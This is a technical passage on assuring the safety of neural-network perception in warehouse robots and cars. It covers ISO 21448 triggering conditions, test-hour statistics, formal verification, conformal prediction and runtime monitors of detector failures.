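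ISO/IEC also warns of drift, in which the surroundings come to differ from the training data, as when a warehouse changes its uniforms or packaging. Even a complete list of failure causes would then go out of date.

### Harm without any fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, is a car-industry standard for systems that cause harm although nothing in them is broken. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in performance, such as a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly. ISO concedes that one could interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it treats them separately because ISO 26262, the industry's functional-safety standard, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it.

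An insufficiency can remain harmless until a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, starts the hazardous reaction. FAME's glossary entry *Triggering condition* (2025) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. In the warehouse, the insufficiency is the camera network's poor detection of crouching people, and the triggering condition is a worker bending down to pick up a label.

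ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a worker walks upright across a well-lit aisle | Area 2: a worker crouches beside a pallet |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested pallet colour that the network handles well | Area 3: a dangerous combination that nobody has thought of |

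Developers search for scenarios in area 3. Finding one moves it to area 2, and an effective countermeasure moves it to area 1. The standard does not require them to find every scenario in area 3. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), they must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets a criterion set beforehand. The recommended methods include long-term fleet tests and exploring real-world scenarios, and monitoring continues after release. Good average performance is not enough, because a network may meet a target in only part of the input space. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points this out for a network that detects cars in lidar data.

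In a master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) states that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) describe one attempt in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. They trained a simulated robot to visit numbered tiles around a circular room while avoiding obstacles. One language model then designed difficult room layouts and another criticised them. A simulator ran each layout 50 times, and the results guided the next designs.

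A dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point led to 144 collisions and two time-outs. A layout with fewer obstacles near the start reduced the collisions to 89 but increased the time-outs to 15. Another layout, which blocked the most direct routes, caused no collisions or time-outs, although a developer might have expected it to be the hardest. Hodge and colleagues note that an obstacle may be hazardous only when other obstacles are in particular places. Their method found more failures than random layouts did, but it explored a narrower range of layouts, so it adds entries to area 2 but does not show how many remain in area 3.

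### Errors in components that nobody classed as safety-relevant

A list of causes can also omit a whole component because engineers judged it harmless in an earlier analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) analyses a car that offers hands-off driving only on motorways and uses a perception component to determine whether it is on one. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily the driver can control it. Abbaspour and colleagues rated unintended activation of hands-off driving 2 on each scale. That combination is classed as "quality management", which carries no specific safety-integrity requirement.

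The same component can still contribute to a crash. If it mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving and the driver may accept. The car can then compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit another vehicle. ISO 21448 requires a further risk assessment here, however rare the situation is, because the hazard could injure someone and is not generally controllable. The case is hypothetical, but it illustrates how a low rating can remove a network from scrutiny. A warehouse network that reports empty aisles to save time would deserve the same scrutiny if the robot drove faster in those aisles.

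### Silent failures

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), written by the head of a company in this field, describes a silent failure as one in which a system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. No program crashes and no component reports an error. The paper also counts a movement as a silent failure if the system allows it without enough evidence that it is safe, even if nobody gets hurt.

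Or's example is a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m.

A pallet blocks the robot's view, so the robot can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor. But its outdated map shows a free aisle, and the planner proposes a shortcut. The motor controller may accept the command if it treats the map as valid.

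The network's own confidence score is weak protection because it usually comes from the same calculation as the wrong answer. Research cited by Or also shows that networks can be overconfident, especially in conditions unlike their training data. A hardware self-test doesn't help either. It can detect a scanner's short-circuited output because the fault measurably changes how the scanner behaves, but a network that misses a worker is running exactly as its developers released it.

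Some perception failures leave visible signs. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, its perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed braking. A separate monitor might detect that instability, but there would be much less for it to detect if the system were consistently and confidently wrong.

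### Ordinary software has unknown bugs too

One objection is that this standard is unfair, because assessors accept large conventional programs in safety functions even though nobody has a complete list of their bugs. The comparison is partly right, since software bugs and network errors are both systematic. The lack of a complete list therefore cannot disqualify a network on its own.

Conventional software and trained networks differ in the evidence that takes the place of a complete list of failure causes. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain that engineers check conventional software against a deductive specification, which states how it should behave in particular situations. The specification of a learned system is inductive, because it comes from the choice of data and training objective. Reviewers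 of conventional software can test each written requirement, and they can read a short program, such as the robot's speed cap, in full. They can also trace a bug to particular lines and work out what else depends on them, whereas retraining a network can change its behaviour on any input.

ISO/IEC suggests that developers instead check that the data include every hazardous scenario they have identified, that the tests cover reasonable variations, that there are enough examples, and that small changes in the input do not disrupt the results. These checks provide useful evidence, but they start from hazards already identified. ISO/IEC also cautions that even well-designed data do not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

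The usual reasons for trusting software despite its unknown bugs are much weaker for a camera network, because it has a very large input space and no written specification. This is a difference of degree between trained networks and conventional software, because millions of lines of badly specified code may be harder to analyse than a network with two inputs.

### Could interpretability supply the list?

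Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network computes its outputs. ISO/IEC considers analysing the model the harder route to verification, but notes that a fully successful analysis would in theory put the network in Class I, its class for AI that engineers can handle under existing functional-safety standards.

After retraining, one inequality gives a complete list of the invented detector's misses. The detector reports a person when 1.5h + 1.5c > 1, so it misses everyone for whom h + c is at most about 0.67.

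For a real detector, researchers first have to find out what the intermediate values represent. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) took a step toward this by identifying which part of an object detector had failed when it missed an object. This diagnosis helps developers repair the detector, but it comes after the miss.

Even if researchers knew what every neuron in the camera network responded to, engineers would still have to work out which combinations of posture, light and background make the network miss a worker. They would also need to know what values the neurons take when a worker crouches under a failing lamp, which depends on the warehouse as well as the network.

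Work from 2025 and 2026 on physical systems offers little evidence that interpretability can yet supply a complete list of failure causes. The National Academies note that researchers can extract understandable behaviours from learned robot controllers, but this does not necessarily ensure safe operation. According to Or, models that turn images and instructions into movements may spread their reasoning over representations that are difficult to inspect or verify. Hodge and colleagues inferred their triggering conditions from the robot's behaviour in simulation, without explaining the network's internal calculation. Abbaspour and colleagues attribute their hypothetical crash to a "latent learning problem", a kind of cause, without specifying the mechanism.

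A partial explanation could still prevent accidents. If researchers found that the camera network relied heavily on high-visibility vests, engineers could add "worker without a vest" to the known triggering conditions and test that case before the robot encountered one.

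## How far testing and formal proof can bound a network's errors

Engineers who cannot list the causes of a network's failures can still try to measure how often it fails, or to prove that it never fails on a certain set of inputs. Measuring the failure rate takes a very large number of operating hours. A proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tried, but engineers must first define the set mathematically.

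### Test hours and the rule of three

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera network fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, with each failure independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in T hours is then e^(−λT). After a failure-free test, engineers can reject any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The rate on the borderline satisfies

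e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failures in T hours gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/T.

Showing with 95% confidence that a network's failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 2, takes 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years on one robot. The limit of SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ per hour, takes ten times as long. A single failure in a test of T hours raises the bound to about 4.7/T. To have a good chance of passing, the network needs a failure rate far below the target. A network that fails at exactly 10⁻⁶ per hour has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure, and one with a tenth of that rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once.

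*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability of software such as flight controls. The paper's target is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000.

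They also considered extrapolating from the rate at which repairs improve a program. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to build several versions of a program and multiply their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Developers would therefore have to measure the rate of shared failures directly, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable system.

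Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". IEC 61508 still recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

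### What the test hours must be like

The rule of three assumes that the test is representative, meaning that conditions such as dark corners, holiday crowds and crouching workers occur as often in the test as in later use. A test that runs from January to November will miss a triggering condition that arises only in December.

It also assumes that the system stays the same, so a failure-free record with the old parameters does not automatically apply to a retrained network.

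The assumption of independence is hard to meet. A hundred robots in one warehouse share the same lamps, floor and uniforms, so an hour with all of them is less informative than an hour with one robot in each of a hundred warehouses. Finally, someone has to notice the failures. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it. When the camera network misses a worker who is safely out of the way, the robot's behaviour may not reveal the error.

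### What fleets and simulators add

Butler and Finelli assumed that developers could rarely afford more than ten test units. That assumption no longer holds for large fleets, and robotaxi companies now use accumulated mileage to estimate crash rates. A thousand warehouse robots running around the clock would log 8.76 million hours a year, so they would reach the 3 million hours needed for the SIL 2 limit in about four months. Testing to Butler and Finelli's own target would still take this fleet more than 3,000 years.

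But developers of learned systems like to retrain often. If they release new parameters every month, each version accumulates only 730,000 hours, and a perfect record gives a bound of 3/730,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The robots also need some other safety function to protect people while the fleet gathers the evidence.

In simulation, a thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would complete 3 million hours of testing in under two weeks. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated warehouse, and it carries over to the real one only if the simulator's images are realistic and dangerous situations occur as often as they do in reality. The National Academies list the mismatch between simulated and real data as one of the main causes of distribution shift, a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use. Simulation is therefore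 much better for finding failures than for establishing how rare they are.

### From missed frames to dangerous hours

Developers usually report a camera network's accuracy per image, whereas a safety integrity level (SIL) limits dangerous failures per hour. At 10 frames a second, the network processes 36,000 frames an hour. If a person is always in view and the network misses them in one frame out of 10,000, that averages 3.6 misses an hour.

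Whether that is dangerous depends on how the misses cluster. One missed frame hardly matters, because the next arrives a tenth of a second later. Suppose the robot is in danger only after five misses in a row, during which it travels 1 m at full speed. If the misses are independent, five in a row start at a rate of about

36,000 × (10⁻⁴)⁵ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per hour,

which is effectively never. But the same average results if the network misses someone for 36 consecutive frames once every ten hours. The robot would then travel 7.2 m without detecting the person. The second pattern is much more realistic for a frozen network looking at a worker who stays crouched.

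Butler and Finelli convert an hourly target into a target per input by dividing it by the number of inputs per hour, which here gives 10⁻⁶ / 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This treats every wrong output as a system failure, which is right for a program in which a single error can crash an aircraft but far too strict for a camera network whose misses are isolated.

Clustering also weakens the test evidence. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent images without a miss would give a bound of 10⁻⁴ per image. But 30,000 consecutive frames at 10 frames per second are only 50 minutes of video, and may show the same few workers in the same few postures. It makes more sense to count separate encounters with people, and to define a failure as leaving someone undetected for longer than the robot can tolerate.

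### What a verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output with that property, or to find a counterexample. It may run out of time before it does either.

The basic technique is bound propagation. Suppose a toy detector has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

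a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = a − 2b, and the detector reports a person when y exceeds 0.4. An engineer wants to prove that the detector reports a person whenever x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The verifier first bounds each neuron. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 0.9 and 1.3, so a is also in that range. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −0.1 and 0.3, so b is between 0 and 0.3. The lowest output these bounds allow is 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the proof fails.

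The bound is too pessimistic, because a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 cannot occur together. The first requires x₁ = 0.5 and the second requires x₁ = 0.7. To fix this, the verifier splits the problem according to whether b is active:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then b = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 3 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.5.

Both values exceed 0.4, so the detector reports a person for every input in the set, although there are infinitely many of them.

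Each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases a verifier has to check, so 50 such neurons could produce 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cases. Good verifiers avoid most of these by computing tighter bounds, and process many cases at once on a GPU. A larger set of inputs leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive, so the size of the set can matter more than the size of the network.

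### How large a network verifiers can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verifiers on standard problems. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on five sets of problems.

| Network | Size | Inputs that each proof covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Ranges of aircraft states | 139 proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
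| Indoor object classifier | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Camera movements of around 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 proved and 6 disproved, out of 100 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Changes to one image, affecting from one pixel to all of them | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | Small changes to the pixels of one image | 66 proved, out of 72 |
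| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Changes of up to 1 to 15 units in each pixel value | None proved and 36 disproved, out of 45 |

In 2025 the National Academies judged that such methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The VGG16 result suggests that the number of parameters is no longer the main obstacle. The National Academies also objected that the properties these methods prove are very narrow, which is still true. The proofs for the indoor classifier cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the warehouse robot moves 20,000 times as far between two frames.

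Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. It classified 84% of the test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66% would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

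Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the real network rounds its sums, so an output very close to a threshold may cross it despite the proof. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that another program can check.

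### Why "all images containing a pedestrian" is not a usable set

A verifier needs the inputs described by mathematical constraints, such as a lowest and highest value for each pixel. The National Academies ask how anyone could specify this way that an image contains a car. People can recognise a car, but nobody has a formula that separates every image with a car from every image without one. Such a formula would be a perfect car detector, and the robot could use it instead of the network.

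It is impossible to test a network on every image it could receive. Even the small YOLO detector takes 8,112 numbers per image, and with 256 possible values for each, there are more than 10¹⁹⁵⁰⁰ different images.

In practice, engineers take one photograph of a crouching worker and check whether the network's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. The proof covers only images that differ slightly from that photograph, and an image of the worker bending a little further may fall outside that set. If the network misses the worker in the original photograph, a proof that its answer is stable would only show that it misses the worker in every image in the set.

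Another approach is to verify the network together with an image generator. One of the competition's problems joins a network that generates road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in each scene. The combined network's only inputs are the intended distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, all of which are easy to bound. The winning verifier proved 8 of 21 properties of this combined network and disproved 12. The proofs cover every picture the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but a real camera may produce pictures that the generator cannot.

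### Proofs about the whole control loop

The learned planner is easier to specify than the camera network, because its input is a short list of positions and speeds. But showing that one command is safe isn't enough, because each command changes the situation in which the planner chooses the next. Closed-loop reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the planner could give in those states, and uses a model of the robot's motion to calculate a new set that contains every state the robot could reach. It then repeats this from the new set, for a fixed number of steps. If none of the sets includes a collision and the model is right, the robot cannot collide within that time.

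Suppose a robot starts between 4 and 5 m from a pallet, and its planner sets the speed in metres per second to 0.3 times the distance in metres. After half a second, a robot that started at 4 m is at 3.4 m and one that started at 5 m is at 4.25 m, so the range has narrowed from 1 m to 0.85 m. A simple analysis uses only the fact that the speed is between 1.2 and 1.5 m/s. It must therefore allow for the nearest robot moving at the highest speed and the farthest at the lowest, which gives a range of 3.25 to 4.4 m. After another half second, the true range is 0.72 m wide and the calculated one is 1.32 m wide. Over many steps, this growing error can make a safe planner look dangerous. Better methods track how speed depends on distance, or split the starting set into smaller pieces.

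The networks in this research are small. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses nine standard problems. In one, an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes abruptly. Another uses a controller with layers of 100, 100 and 20 neurons. The study replaces continuous motion with discrete time steps, so a proof covers that approximation.

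Current challenges for network verification include scalability and the limited range of properties engineers can express, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends concentrating formal proof on parts whose correctness engineers can specify. In the warehouse robot, those include the speed cap and perhaps a small planner. A proof about the planner would still depend on the camera network detecting the worker.

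### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a statistically justified error margin to a network's outputs without analysing the network. Suppose engineers measure how far the camera network misplaces a person in 199 separate encounters, and the 190th smallest error is 35 cm. The robot then assumes that each new person could be anywhere within 35 cm of the position the network reports.

If the new encounter comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 200 errors, so the probability that it is no larger than the 190th-smallest measured error is at least 190/200, or 95%. This holds for any network, however large or poorly understood, but a poor network gets a wide margin. Engineers have to count a missed person as an infinite error, so if more than nine of the 199 encounters were misses, no finite margin would give this guarantee.

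The 95% is an average over all encounters. If 95% of workers are standing and 5% are crouching, the margin could hold for 97% of the standing workers and only 57% of the crouching ones:

0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.95.

Engineers can calibrate the margin separately for crouching workers, but only if they have already identified crouching as a condition that matters.

High confidence again requires a lot of data. With n measurements, conformal prediction can't guarantee an error probability below 1/(n + 1) with a finite margin, so guaranteeing one in a million takes about a million labelled encounters. The method is therefore more useful for moderate error rates than for the rates in the SIL table. Some verifiers in the 2026 competition offer it for networks too large for an exact proof, and Ladner and colleagues note that it then provides only probabilistic guarantees.

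The guarantee no longer applies if conditions change. New lamps or uniforms may cause larger errors than the engineers measured, which would make the old margin too narrow. The National Academies say that calibration takes comparatively little data, but that the data must match the conditions of use as closely as possible. Developers can keep recalibrating during operation if they have a way to find out the true positions.

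### Verifying a vision-based controller with probabilities

A proof about the control loop can also treat perception errors as random. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states of a system into small tiles and record what the perception component outputs in each. They use these samples to calculate a range for the probability of each output. A program called a model checker then searches those ranges for the probabilities that make the system least likely to succeed.

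The result is a guarantee, with a stated confidence in the data, that the system succeeds with at least a stated probability. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect more data and estimate the probability that perception errors there still lie within the original ranges.

In their first experiment, a simulated agent has 100 steps to get from one corner of a square, 12 units wide, to within 2 units of a target. It must not hit the barriers on two sides. The agent knows its own position but receives a noisy estimate of the target's. The noise is artificial, and the experiment uses no camera images. The team divided the square into 576 tiles and took 200 estimates in each. At a confidence setting of 95%, the method guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.69 from the starting corner.

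In 1,000 runs under unchanged conditions, the agent succeeded every time, so the guarantee was very cautious. The guarantee also depended heavily on tile width. In a separate comparison with the same agent, the guaranteed probability was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide and 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide.

The team then shifted the estimates of the target's position by a constant amount.

| Shift in the estimate | Successful runs | Confidence that the original model still applies |
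|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 units | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.60 units | 26.3% | 0 |
| 3.00 units | 2.5% | 0 |

The method correctly withdrew its guarantee in all ten shifted environments, but each of these shifts cut the success rate to about half or less. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the original model. A warehouse is more likely to change gradually, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect that. The reported confidence is also a median across the tiles, so the confidence for some tiles could be much lower.

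The second experiment does use images. Its task is mountain car, a standard simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and another chooses the direction of the force. Peper and colleagues guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.9991 from two starting states. In both, the car was already moving fast and was only a few steps from the goal. Even that guarantee is weak by functional safety standards. If a robot performed one such manoeuvre a minute, the guarantee would allow a failure about every 19 hours, whereas SIL 2 allows at most one in a million hours.

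## Monitors that detect a failing network at run time

A monitor assesses at run time whether the learned component can still be trusted. Tests and proofs miss some of the camera network's errors, and a monitor may catch one before the robot acts on it. The monitor can examine the network's input, internal values or output, or compare the output with another model's.

### Checks on the input

The simplest input monitor checks whether the robot is within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to operate. It uses other sensors to measure things like position, speed and light level. Engineers can write these checks as ordinary rules and verify them like any short program.

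Other monitors check whether an image resembles the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). If any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, the monitor rejects the image. More elaborate monitors use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images like those in the training data. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike them.

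In the warehouse, such a monitor could detect a dirty lens or a failed lamp. It would probably miss the crouching worker, because the picture as a whole looks ordinary. The network can also interpret an unusual image correctly. When Dario and colleagues added the mildest of three levels of random noise to their test images, the monitor rejected almost all of them, although the network still got about 68% of them right.

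### Activations and confidence scores

A second kind of monitor examines the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each image. Dario and colleagues recorded the ranges these values took during correct detections, and their monitor raised an alarm whenever the values for a new detection fell outside those ranges. Other monitors use the network's confidence score, or run several separately trained networks and measure how much their answers vary.

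Confidence scores are little help when a network misses a person, because there may be no detection to score. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried using low confidence to predict when a lidar-based detector had missed an object. This did worse than guessing, probably because the detector misses more objects in crowded scenes, which also contain more objects that it detects confidently.

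Their own monitor, TRIM, summarises the activations for the whole scene over four successive frames, and a small network uses these summaries to estimate whether the detector has missed something. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. TRIM scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one frame at a time.

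A monitor may not need access to the network's activations. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors that predict when a learned driving planner will choose a path that differs by more than 2 m on average from the recorded one. A monitor using the planner's activations reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one using only the vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding activations to the second monitor brought no statistically clear improvement. Part of the second monitor's advantage comes from the planned path also determining whether a case counts as a failure. But activations also brought no clear improvement when the task was instead to predict events such as contact with the road boundary.

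### Rules about the output

Output monitors check whether the network's results are physically possible and consistent over time. For example, a worker cannot move five metres between two frames. If the list of objects stays exactly the same while the robot's wheels are turning, the output has probably frozen. The monitor can also detect a late list from its timestamp.

Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. One useful rule is that a tracked pedestrian may not vanish inside the field of view:

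G( (tracked ∧ in view) → F[0, 0.3] (detected ∨ out of view) )

G means "always", and F[0, 0.3] means "at some moment within the next 0.3 seconds". So whenever the monitor is tracking a person in view, the network must detect that person again within 0.3 seconds, unless the person leaves the view.

Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 m/s and its network last detected a worker 6 m ahead and 1 m to the left. The worker is missing from the next three lists, which arrive over 0.3 seconds. In that time the robot advances 0.6 m, and a worker walking at up to 1.5 m/s moves at most 0.45 m. The worker must now be 4.95 to 5.85 m ahead and at most 1.45 m to the left. If the camera covers 45° on each side, its view extends at least 4.95 m to the left at that distance. The worker cannot have left the view, so the monitor raises an alarm.

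The robot needs about 1.9 m to stop, and the delay adds 0.6 m, so the alarm comes in time only if a stationary worker was at least 2.5 m ahead when last detected. A shorter window would trigger the alarm earlier, but also on more harmless flickers.

If the network never detects the crouching worker, the monitor has nobody to track and the rule holds, which is a serious gap. A list of detections that has stopped updating also satisfies the rule, because the worker appears in every copy. The monitor also raises a needless alarm when a worker steps behind a pallet, unless the rule allows for hidden people, which requires the monitor to know where the pallets are.

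### Comparison between models

The last kind of monitor runs two or more models on the same scene and raises an alarm when they disagree. It needs no rule about what a person looks like or how people move. Copies of the same model make the same mistakes, so the models should differ in their training data and preferably in their sensors.

| Monitor | Can detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Use in places, light or weather outside the design domain | Errors in normal conditions |
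| Similarity to training images | Dirt, glare, new kinds of scene | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Activations and confidence | Detections with unusual activations or low scores, and some missed objects if the monitor covers the whole scene | Confident errors with ordinary activations |
| Rules about the output | Vanishing objects, impossible positions, late or frozen output | People the network never detected, steady and plausible errors |
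| Comparison between models | Errors on which the models disagree | Errors that all the models make |

### The FAME experiment

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME), which is unrelated to the FAME glossary that defines triggering conditions. The framework turns a written rule into a small program that runs beside the network. Yang and Wang tested it in a driving simulator with a temporal rule requiring that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Checking the rule took less than 0.1% of the computing time that the pedestrian detector used.

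Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios with clear visibility and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. In the difficult scenarios, the detector failed to meet the requirement in 31 runs with no sign of trouble. The monitor caught 29 of these silent failures, or 93.5%. In one of them, glare made the detector miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. In another, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the confidence score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames.

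The monitor missed two cases because its rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, and in both cases the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. No monitor could check that rule, as written, on the road, because it would first have to know which objects were real pedestrians.

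The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% of runs (exact 95% interval). If a run lasted a minute, a 3.6% rate would mean about two false alarms an hour. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm rate for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement, although rain and glare seem more likely to cause false alarms than clear weather.

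The 93.5% is also weak evidence of how well the monitor catches dangerous errors that the safety rule doesn't describe. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector's output broke that rule, and the monitor checks the same rule, so the figure indicates that the monitor checks its rule reliably.

### Does a detection rate count as diagnostic coverage?

Yang and Wang argue that FAME can provide the diagnostic coverage (the rate-weighted share of dangerous failures detected) that ISO 26262 requires of a safety mechanism. A coverage of 93.5% would be "medium" on the hardware scale, which has boundaries at 60%, 90% and 99%.

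Thirty-one failures are too few to support even that. The exact 95% interval for 29 out of 31 runs from about 79% to 99%, so the true rate could be "low", "medium" or barely "high". To show 90% coverage with 95% confidence, a monitor would have to catch 29 failures out of 29, and to show 99% coverage it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

More test cases would narrow the interval but would not supply the weights for each kind of failure. Suppose a monitor catches every failure in which a pedestrian vanishes from the network's output, but none in which the network mislabels one. In a test with 29 vanishing pedestrians and two mislabelled ones, it catches 93.5% of failures. If the two kinds of failure are equally common in the warehouse, it catches only 50% there, which counts as no coverage.

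A laser scanner's failure modes occur in roughly the same proportions from one building to the next, but those of a camera-based neural network vary with the lamps, clothing and layout, and retraining can change them. In FAME's difficult scenarios, the proportions also depended on how much fog and glare the experimenters added.

A detection rate on chosen test cases therefore estimates how well the monitor catches the failures in the test. It isn't diagnostic coverage, because it leaves out how often each kind of failure occurs in use. Developers could try to estimate those frequencies from long periods of representative operation, but someone would have to find the failures that both the network and the monitor had missed. Developers needed the monitor because they lacked evidence about the network, and reliable frequencies for every kind of failure would already supply much of that evidence.

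### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of monitor in an automated car. The function monitor compares the object lists from several different perception networks. It includes only objects inside a "safe zone" around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the lists differ in an object's class, distance or dimensions by more than the hazard analysis allows, the monitor raises a flag. The anomaly monitor uses methods such as autoencoders to check the camera image for anything unlike the training data.

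The design has a planned order of reactions:

1. If one network disagrees with the majority, the car excludes its output and combines the others.
2. If the scene contains an anomaly, the car switches to a perception program without AI, which groups nearby lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians.
3. If the car cannot continue safely, it carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop.
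4. If the car cannot resolve the problem itself, a remote operator can change its settings, stop it, drive it remotely or send someone to help.

Each flag also starts a recording, which developers can use for retraining.

Aslam and colleagues tried each monitor once in a car park, using a Volkswagen ID.3. To test the function monitor, they placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network found no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor raised a flag and the car made an emergency stop. Two networks cannot form a majority, so the disagreement showed that something was wrong but not which network to exclude.

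In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After the network was retrained with the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised a flag.

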